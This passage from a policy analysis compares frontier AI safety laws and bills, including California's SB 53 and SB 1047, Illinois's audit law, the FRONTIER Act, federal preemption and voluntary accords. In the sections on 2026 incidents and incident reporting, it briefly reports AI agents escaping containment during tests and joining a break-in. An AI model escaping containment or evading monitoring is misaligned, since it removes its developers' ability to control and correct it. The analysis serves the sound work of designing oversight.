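Which reading is stronger depends on whom the new duties would cover, and OpenAI did not specify this in the passages journalists quoted. If the duties applied only to large frontier developers, they would fall on a handful of companies, most of them able to pay, and startups would be no worse off. If they applied to every developer of a frontier model, a company with $480 million in revenue would have to build the same monitoring as OpenAI, and Kimura's argument would be strong.

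A narrower version of the competitive motive is more plausible. OpenAI had already begun to pay for these safeguards, and a law would make Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI pay for them too. Anthropic had made much the same argument for SB 53 in 2025, when it wrote of a "level playing field". This motive is self-interested, but it can still lead to a better rule. Kimura himself said the protections might be needed and might also help OpenAI.

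The request was also modest. In the quoted passages, OpenAI did not ask for outside audits, higher penalties or a ban on releasing dangerous models, all of which had been removed from the two state bills. OpenAI would still decide how to monitor its models unless the legislature wrote a standard.

OpenAI still changed its position. In 2024 it told Wiener that the federal government should manage dangers such as biological weapons, and in 2025 it asked to be excused from state rules on the basis of European or federal arrangements. By August 2026 it wanted California to regulate what happens inside OpenAI's own training runs. According to Engadget, it also hinted that Congress had not supplied a federal framework and that state laws could become the basis for a national standard. OpenAI still wanted national rules, but was now pursuing them through California.

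## Disclosure laws compared with prescriptive safety rules

Under SB 53, a developer decides whether to monitor a model during training, and then has to follow whatever it wrote in its framework. OpenAI asked California to add a monitoring duty that, unlike most of the law, would let the state make that decision for every company the duty covered.

Under a disclosure law, the developer chooses the safety standard and the state punishes dishonesty and broken promises. Under a prescriptive law, the legislature or a regulator chooses the standard, and a company that falls short breaks the law even if it was honest and followed its own plan. A prescriptive law can name a test and a passing score, or it can set a limit on risk and let the company decide how to meet it. California's legislature tried the second approach in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed.

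### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, regardless of the developer's revenue. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction, mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from certain cyberattacks or from crimes by a poorly supervised model, and other harms of similar gravity.

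Under SB 1047, developers would still have written their own plans, called "safety and security protocols", and would have had to publish them with limited redactions and carry them out as written. SB 1047 thus already contained the central duty of SB 53, but its protocols also had to meet two conditions that an SB 53 framework does not. The protections, if carried out, had to be good enough to satisfy a duty to take reasonable care against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively and in enough detail for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the company had followed them. A promise of outside testing "as appropriate" would probably have failed the second condition.

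The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, or from using it themselves except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. Before training began, a developer had to be able to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled. Members of Congress revived the shutdown idea in July 2026 with the AI Kill Switch Act, according to *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws* (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026).

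Several provisions would have helped the state check and enforce compliance. Developers would have had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, hire an independent auditor every year, and send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an order, damages or a penalty. For violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations. For $100 million of computing power, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

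SB 1047 relied on reasonable care, a standard that courts apply in ordinary negligence cases. It named no test for biological weapons and set no score that a model had to stay below. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of the developer's safety protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with those of companies with similarly powerful models. A weak protocol would therefore have been evidence against the developer.

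SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect. SB 1047 prohibited misleading statements about a protocol only where they already violated another state law, while SB 53 created a new ban on misleading statements that covers catastrophic risk more generally.

### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous, and that the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring how people used a model and so imposing strict standards on even a large system's most basic functions. He wanted any regulation to be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do.

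Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and he accepted that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

Newsom's first two objections also apply to SB 53, which he signed a year later. That law uses the same 10^26 threshold, excludes smaller companies from its main duties through a revenue test, and takes no account of where a model is deployed. Only his demand for evidence distinguishes the two bills, because a duty to disclose can be useful before anybody knows what standard to set. Wiener called the veto a setback for oversight of "massive corporations", according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, and noted that Newsom had criticised the bill partly for not going far enough.

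Other legislators at first kept the stricter approach. When Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill in July 2025, New York's legislature had just passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have barred some releases. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the differences between the bills as a sign that the debate was unsettled.

### The case for disclosure

In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Anthropic's quick biology tests give his argument some support, because they became uninformative once the company's models passed most of them. If a law had used those tests to decide which models could be released, Anthropic would have had to withhold models over results it considered inconclusive.

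A second argument for disclosure is that it produces the evidence needed to write better rules. Bommasani and colleagues made this case before California passed SB 53. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian Reason Foundation, adds that researchers still lack agreed standards for dangerous behaviour in AI models, and that incident reports and published frameworks let legislators build rules around "demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical harms".

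The Reason Foundation also warns against fixed numerical thresholds. It estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months, halving the computing power needed to reach the same ability. SB 53's threshold is 10^26 operations. At that rate, a model that needed that many when Newsom signed the law in September 2025 would need about 2.5 × 10^25 by May 2028, so a company could build an equally capable model without owing any duties under the law.

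This criticism is fair, but it applies more to SB 53 than to SB 1047. Under SB 1047, a state agency would have updated the threshold every year by regulation, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, and the legislature has to pass it.

Some supporters of a light approach worry more about political power than about bad tests. Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and has since joined OpenAI, discusses a licensing body like the Food and Drug Administration in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*. He argues that no single agency could master the range of risks that AI poses, and that both the industry and its opponents would press it for favourable decisions. His argument does not apply directly to SB 1047, which would not have required officials to approve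 models in advance.

Koonin (2026) is more pessimistic in *Regulating AI Development*, a Hoover Institution working paper. He considers regulating domestic AI use broadly feasible, but argues that structural features of frontier development weaken traditional regulation of the models themselves. Other critics consider even disclosure requirements too burdensome. The free-market R Street Institute includes the RAISE Act in its "AI Terrible Ten" list of objectionable laws and warns of "mountains of paperwork".

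### The case against disclosure alone

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls SB 53 a good first step and aims its criticism mainly at proposals to copy the law nationally. It quotes Newsom as saying the law "does a little, not enough". The group's central complaint is that the law sets no minimum standard for a company's commitments, so even a very weak framework is lawful.

One argument for disclosure laws is that publication puts pressure on the weakest company, because customers, journalists and researchers can compare its framework with its rivals'. But companies were already under that pressure when the median framework scored 18% on SaferAI's criteria. Another argument is that nobody yet knows what the minimum standard should be, which is a good reason not to write a required test score into law. But a legislature can require reasonable care without knowing the right score, as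 California's voted to do in 2024.

A reasonable-care rule would leave a company uncertain whether its safeguards were good enough until a court ruled on them, and only a handful of other developers could serve as a comparison. Cautious companies might hold back useful models, while others might release theirs and hope for a lenient judge.

Critics also point out that SB 53 provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. Ziosi and the other members of the Carnegie Endowment group, who support the law, partly concede this. They write that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and better reporting of serious incidents to the government. The Reason Foundation worries that the reports could become a formality, since companies must file quarterly summaries even if nothing has changed. If nobody analyses them, it argues, the exercise could discredit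 transparency and push legislators toward "heavier tools".

Americans for Responsible Innovation also argues that a federal copy of SB 53 would be hard to keep up to date, because Congress can take years to amend a law even when most members agree it should. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year, so the objection is much weaker there.

### One dangerous model under both laws

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from the European example, spends $400 million on computing power to train a new model. Testers find that the model can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen. Larkfield's filter blocks only 70% of attempts to get this help and would take months to improve, and a rival is about to release a competing model. In its framework, Larkfield says it will apply mitigations to such a model "as appropriate", but does not rule out releasing it.

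| Question | SB 53 | SB 1047 as passed |
|---|---|---|
| What must Larkfield do before release? | Publish a summary of the risk assessment and its results | Assess the risk, keep repeatable test records and take reasonable care over safeguards |
| Can it release the model? | Yes, if it follows its framework | Not if the risk is unreasonable |
| Can its own staff use the model? | Yes, with a summary of any risk assessment to the state | Not if the risk is unreasonable, except for training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance |
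| How would officials find out? | From the public summary and the internal-use summaries | From a signed statement within 30 days of release, and a yearly audit |
| What could the Attorney General do about a release? | Nothing under SB 53 if Larkfield was honest and followed its framework | Seek a court order, and a penalty of up to $40 million if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat |

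Under SB 53, Larkfield could release the model the next day without fixing the filter. It would have to summarise the finding about pathogens, and it could not tell the public that the filter had solved the problem. Customers might object, and the Attorney General might invoke another law, as he did with OpenAI.

The question under SB 1047 would be whether the remaining risk was unreasonable. If comparable developers had filters that blocked 95% of attempts, Larkfield would have a weak defence and would probably have to delay the release. If their filters were no better than its own, it could cite that in its defence, but the comparison would not decide the case. Larkfield could also argue that the model offered only information that ordinary people could already find elsewhere, which the bill excluded. A judge would probably hear these arguments after the release, since the bill required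 no advance approval.

A law with a fixed test would produce a quicker answer. Suppose it required every such filter to block 95% of a published list of 500 dangerous requests. Larkfield's filter would fail, and nobody would need a trial to establish that. But the company could then train the filter on the 500 requests, score 99% and release a model that still helped anyone who worded those requests differently. The regulator could keep the list secret and change it often, but this would require expert staff and a secure way to run the test.

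### Outside verifiers in California

Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that fall between disclosure laws and prescriptive rules. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors the state recognises as competent to assess the risks of AI systems. A company can pay its verifier market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, and the company cannot control the verifier. The agency must also write procedures for removing verifiers that misrepresent their work or have conflicts of interest.

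The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies to help identify standards. Their work could gradually produce the agreed methods that supporters of disclosure say are missing.

Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make a company liable. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework". An earlier version would have created a state AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), but the final law leaves the work to the existing agency.

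Companies have one legal reason to take part. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under one of these standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The wording refers to whether the audit was performed and does not mention its findings, though a court would presumably want to read them.

Under SB 53, a company that promises to use a verifier could be legally required to do so. If Larkfield wrote in its framework that a state-designated verifier would test every model above its biological threshold, it would risk a penalty by skipping a test. This still depends on Larkfield being willing to make the promise.

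The second law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a 2025 version that would also have let the public report auditors for misconduct, and that state officials estimated would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. By comparison, the maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

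Voluntary verification is most likely to attract companies that expect to pass. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring yearly audits from 2028, and California would too if it adopted the mandatory independent testing that Newsom recommended in November. But an audit of whether a company followed its own framework would not have stopped Larkfield's release, because Larkfield's framework allowed it.

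### Government standards and orders to correct

Other intermediate designs let the government decide more. Under the proposal in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), developers would still write their own frameworks, but these would have to meet federal standards. Government examiners would do most of the checking at first. Accredited private firms would work under their supervision, and in the last phase the government would assign one verifier to each area of risk instead of leaving every choice of verifier to the company. Assigning verifiers would remove much of their incentive to please the companies they check.

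Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that private firms could take over more of the checking as their industry matures. But its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* insists that the government must always keep the authority to act when private checks fail. Ball strikes a different balance, giving the private sector much of the work of verifying safety claims.

A regulator with the power to order corrections could deal with Larkfield without a fixed test. The European Commission already has this power under the AI Act. Its officials could read Larkfield's results, decide that a filter failing three times in ten is inadequate, and order the company to improve it or restrict access to the model. They would not have needed to foresee this problem when they wrote the rules.

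Officials could use the same power arbitrarily or for political reasons. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, wants any government attempt to restrict an AI model to come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and the possibility of a congressional override. These protections would slow decisions, so a regulator would probably also need a short-term emergency power that a court could review afterwards.

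### What the incidents of 2026 show

The incidents of 2026 have so far done little to show that disclosure laws produce evidence. Hugging Face revealed the July break-in, and OpenAI then published an account that SB 53 probably did not require. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, adds that OpenAI did not report a May incident involving RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. The company also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty over what the European duty covers may be part of the reason. California's first annual summary of incidents is not due until January 2027, so it is too early to know what the state's reporting system will produce.

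SB 1047 would have given California a stronger basis for demanding a report on the July break-in. Developers would have had 72 hours to report certain events, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. The state would have had to show that the event increased the risk of a critical harm, but not that anyone was hurt or that the model had deceived OpenAI.

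The bill's best-known provision, the ban on dangerous releases, would not have helped much, because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test and the ban did not apply to training or "reasonable evaluation". California could have argued that a badly isolated and poorly monitored test was not reasonable, or that OpenAI had neglected the bill's broader duty of care. The required shutdown capability would also have helped little while nobody at the company knew an attack was under way.

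The most serious known failure of 2026 supports the case for disclosure laws. In 2024 the legislature concentrated on the release of models, but this failure happened before release. A detailed statute about release tests would not have covered it. SB 1047 might have, but only because some of its duties were broad.

Defenders of voluntary judgement can also cite Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to withhold its Mythos model from general release because of the model's hacking ability. No Californian rule required this. But Anthropic has long presented itself as unusually careful, so its decision is weak evidence of what a company with Larkfield's framework and a rival close behind would do.

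The incidents have weakened the argument that legislators know too little to set any standard. The Carnegie group writes that risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed are now "serious, documented concerns", and expects such incidents to become more frequent. LawAI noted that by August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed failures to contain AI agents. The AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, so moving tests from companies to officials would not by itself make the tests safe.

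The same kind of failure at four organisations is a reasonable basis for a narrow rule on isolating and monitoring agents during tests, which is close to what OpenAI requested. The incidents do not provide similar evidence on biological weapons. A statute that set a threshold for those would still depend on inconclusive laboratory studies like those Anthropic described when it revised its policy in February.

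## Framework laws and bills beyond California, New York and the EU

Illinois has enacted the outside audit requirement that legislators removed from the Californian and New York bills. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Similar bills have failed or stalled in Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts. Members of Congress have also proposed a federal framework law but disagree mainly about how much state law it should displace.

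### Illinois and its yearly audit

SB 315 requires the same large developers as SB 53 to write a framework covering the same ten topics. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the disclosure and whistleblower duties begin on 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties follow a year later. Only the Illinois Attorney General can enforce the act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York.

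Every year, a large developer must hire an independent third party to check its compliance. Hoodline's *Illinois Puts Big AI on the Hot Seat* (2026), a local news report, says that the developer must keep the full audit report for as long as it offers the model and for five years afterward. It must also publish a redacted version and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Hoodline dates the first audits to 2027, but Skadden and the other law firms say 2028.

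If a company's framework promises that a safety committee will approve every high-risk release, but the committee never meets, California's Attorney General would probably find out only if an employee reported it. An Illinois auditor could ask for the minutes but could not order the company to convene the committee, and the state would still have to sue.

Audits could also make frameworks vaguer. In the earlier example of a developer choosing between a precise and a vague promise, the precise one was worth $900,000 a year and had an expected cost of $1.15 million. If an audit raised the chance of discovering a breach from 25% to 75%, that cost would triple to $3.45 million. But a developer that expects an audit may break fewer promises. If the audit also cut the chance of a breach from 10% to 2%, the expected cost would be $690,000, and the precise promise would be worth making.

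### Bills in Utah, Michigan and Massachusetts

Republican state representative Doug Fiefia sponsored Utah's HB 286. It covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). These developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. Whistleblowers could have sued. The bill would also have required a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably access, a subject SB 53 does not cover.

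The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to "an unfixable bill". The bill then died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia later said he had withdrawn it and plans to bring it back in the coming session. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Opposing the White House evidently did not turn most Republican primary voters against him, though they may have had other reasons to choose him.

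Michigan's HB 4668 would require outside audits, as the Illinois act does. Massachusetts's S. 2630 would only require developers to disclose whether they use outside assessors, as California does. In a comparison that runs to June 2026, CSIS judged the Michigan bill far from final approval and thought its audit clause might be dropped, as California's was. It also found that none of the newer bills it studied in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had revived SB 1047's shutdown requirement. State legislators seem to be converging on requiring developers to publish frameworks, while still disagreeing about who should check them.

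### South Korea's national law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is the closest national counterpart outside the EU. Its safety duties apply to AI systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. Developers of these systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

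The Korean duty resembles the EU's more than California's, because the company answers to a ministry and does not have to publish a framework. The ministry can order a company to correct a breach, and can fine it up to 30 million won, or about $20,000, if it disobeys. The government promised a grace period of at least a year on fines. The fine would be negligible for a large developer, so the ministry's orders matter more than the penalty.

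### How federal law displaces state law

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, so Congress can displace, or preempt, state laws on a subject. It can set a ceiling, which displaces both stricter and weaker state laws, or a floor, which displaces only weaker ones.

Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and Utah passed a law with a 48-hour deadline. California now allows 15 days and New York 72 hours.

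| State deadline | If the federal rule is a ceiling | If the federal rule is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | Displaced | Displaced |
| New York, 72 hours | Displaced | Probably no practical effect, since the deadlines match |
| Utah (invented), 48 hours | Displaced | Stands |

Under a ceiling, a company would have one deadline nationwide. Under a floor, it would also have to meet Utah's shorter deadline. Deadlines are easy to rank, but many other state rules are not. If one law requires a public summary and another a longer confidential report, a court would have to decide which protects people better.

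### The executive order of December 2025

On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to discourage such laws through Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025. It directed the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal programme that funds internet access.

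An executive order directs federal agencies and cannot itself cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center, argued within days (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). The task force has to persuade a judge that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a draft policy statement based on a similar theory. The draft treats a law like Colorado's AI Act as void to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation.

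Neither effort had produced a court ruling by late November, but pressure can work without one. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act, and the state replaced it with a lighter law in May 2026, before any court decided the cases. The White House letter to Utah's Senate worked even faster. California, New York and Illinois have nevertheless kept their framework laws, and New York and Illinois completed theirs after Trump signed the order.

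### The Great American AI Act draft

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would support displacing state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI (2026). Trahan said she joined him because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model.

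The draft covered frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. It would have required them to publish a framework, publish a safety report before releasing a new frontier model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests models. The Center would also have licensed the private organisations that audited the developers.

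In return, states would have been barred for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance* (2026) notes that general state laws and ordinary lawsuits would have survived. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the clause could displace the framework laws in California, New York and Illinois.

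The clause drew objections from both parties. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use it in court to get state measures struck down. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican congressman from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter".

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the safety part of the draft and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers of developer, and each tier also has the duties of the tier below it. The bill measures a company's size by its revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates.

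| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a transparency report for each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Write, publish and follow a framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit; register |
| Very large | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its protections are adequate |

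A company with $480 million in revenue is exempt from California's framework duty, but it would be a large developer under this bill if it had spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Because the bill's revenue threshold is low, it covers companies that spend heavily on AI while still earning fairly little.

A federal bill would require large developers to write, implement and comply with their frameworks, using the same wording as California's SB 53. It would also create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days after enactment to set minimum requirements for frameworks. California has no official with that power. The Under Secretary would also define which changes to a framework are material, which SB 53 leaves developers to decide.

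The penalty for breaking a framework would be up to $1 million for each day the violation continued. If a company sold a model for 90 days without a promised outside test, and a court treated the whole period as one continuing breach, the maximum penalty would be $90 million. Courts could also order the company to comply.

The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes any loss of control of a frontier model and any unauthorised access to its weights, even if nobody is hurt. The Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI told California that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests, so under the bill it might have had to file dozens of federal reports.

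The bill is weaker than SB 53 on false statements. Its bans cover only particular documents, such as transparency reports, registration statements and reports under the verification scheme, while SB 53 covers any statement about catastrophic risk from a developer's models. A misleading blog post about safety would probably not breach the federal bans.

### How a verifier would judge a company's protections

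The compliance audit would check whether a large developer followed its framework. A very large developer's verifier would have to assess whether the framework and protections are good enough. The verifier would report at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, and recommend corrections. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

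Its benchmark is that a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company from earlier examples, expects a model to bring $30 billion in benefits, and a misused pathogen would cost $1 trillion. At a 1% chance of that disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at a 5% chance the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails.

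This is a real safety standard, which neither SB 53 nor SB 315 contains, but it could allow a profitable model to be very dangerous. The definition does not specify whose benefits count, or whether a verifier should subtract benefits that a safer rival would have provided anyway. It also depends on a probability that nobody can yet estimate well.

The company would choose and pay its verifier, which would give the verifier a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the bill would require the Under Secretary to revoke the licence of a verifier whose approved models turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But injured people could sue a licensed verifier only for wilful misconduct.

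*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, points out that the June draft gave most of these responsibilities to the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but the bill does not mention the center. The Under Secretary would therefore have to hire staff while writing three sets of rules in six months.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, sale or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No Californian official has this power. The Secretary would normally give the developer a chance to respond and fix the problem before issuing a provisional order, but could skip this step in an urgent case.

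1. Larkfield has until 11 June to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary must show adequate evidence for the order.
2. If Larkfield asks on 11 June, the Secretary must decide by 11 July.
3. The provisional order lapses on 16 July at the latest, so any final order must come before then.
4. A final order issued on 12 July expires on 10 October, unless the Secretary renews it on the basis of new findings.

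The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Larkfield normally could not challenge the provisional order in court until the final order was issued, when a federal court in Washington could review it. A mistaken provisional order could therefore keep a product off the market for weeks.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, which would protect developers from improvised orders. In June the administration had used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The clause might not prevent such controls, because a court might decide that they rest on other grounds.

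### What would happen to SB 53 and the other state laws

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers covering outside audits, incident reporting, and disclosure about catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. A company could cite that summary to argue that all three are void. A state could answer that its law is not "new", but the bill would also forbid states to enforce such laws, which supports the company's argument.

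The clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft, and it preserves state laws on children's safety, state purchasing and the use of AI. It also has no expiry date, whereas the June draft would have returned the states' powers after three years.

A state attorney general could still sue over a broken framework by opting in to the federal scheme, unless the US Attorney General had sued first. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could probably continue too, because it relies on general laws, but any part that depended on a breach of SB 53 would be at risk. California's whistleblower protection would also become much less useful, because SB 53 would have few valid duties left whose breach employees could report. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the federal bill offers whistleblowers no route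 of its own.

If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the state duties would apparently lapse that day, but large developers would not need a federal framework until 1 March 2028. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far, wants the state laws to stay in force until their replacements are ready (Capitol Releases).

### Trahan's revision of 19 November

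On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that would make federal requirements a minimum for state laws instead of a maximum. The act would override only state laws that are less protective. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may proceed without him. None of the reported changes concerns the licensed verifiers or the emergency orders.

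Illinois's audit requirement shows how hard the comparison could be. Illinois and the federal bill both require a yearly compliance audit in similar terms, but the federal requirement covers some companies that Illinois's does not. Illinois, however, has a penalty of up to $3 million for repeat violations. Someone would have to decide whether to compare whole laws or single clauses. The full text, which might answer this, had not appeared by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

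The Computer & Communications Industry Association, the trade group in that title, wants one national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, argues that differing state rules cost small companies most and may drive some services out of a state. A national floor would not solve this for him, because any state could still set stricter rules. Butler would rather have Congress adopt the strongest state protections nationally, which would leave states with little reason to add their own.

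### Company proposals and rival bills

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June 2026. It calls for evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits, and a "procurement gate", presumably a condition for selling to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for relying on evaluation methods and metrics that do not yet exist. The same objection applies to the FRONTIER Act's verifiers, though that bill at least assigns an official to approve their methods.

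Anthropic has proposed a narrower federal law, based on public frameworks and system cards, that would leave most of the checking to the public. CSIS found that the company's 2025 transparency proposal was the only one of nine schemes without measures to protect models from theft, and called this surprising.

Three other proposals would give the government a larger role:

- **The AI Kill Switch Act** would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. It covers systems that cost over $100 million to train and earn an outside provider at least $500 million a year.
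- **The American AI Security Act** would make developers give the National Security Agency access to a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension. Release would generally depend on following the agency's recommendations, unless the government missed its deadline.
- **The SAFE AI Act** is the name of two separate proposals. Senator Mark Warner's, from July, would have the federal standards agency NIST lead the testing and verification of models. In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the other.

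Representative Ted Lieu introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, but his bill might not have covered it. Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) explains that, under the bill, a reportable incident must happen outside structured testing and the system must be offered to third parties. The agents in the break-in had escaped from a test, and one of the models was unreleased. The FRONTIER Act also applies to internal use, so it fits that event better.

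### The voluntary alternative

The Trump administration has preferred agreements that companies can leave. An executive order of 2 June 2026 lets developers give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

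On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. An auditor hired under the accord would have no duty to the public, whereas an Illinois developer must send its audit report to the Attorney General.

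State law can indirectly give such promises some force. A company that copied the accord's terms into its Californian framework would have to follow them, and falsely claiming to honour the accord could breach SB 53's ban on misleading statements, as with the Seoul commitments. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could weaken both uses of state law.

### Congress after the November elections

The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. From January 2027 they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need at least four Republicans. A framework law would also need either Trump's signature or substantial Republican support to override his veto, which takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate.

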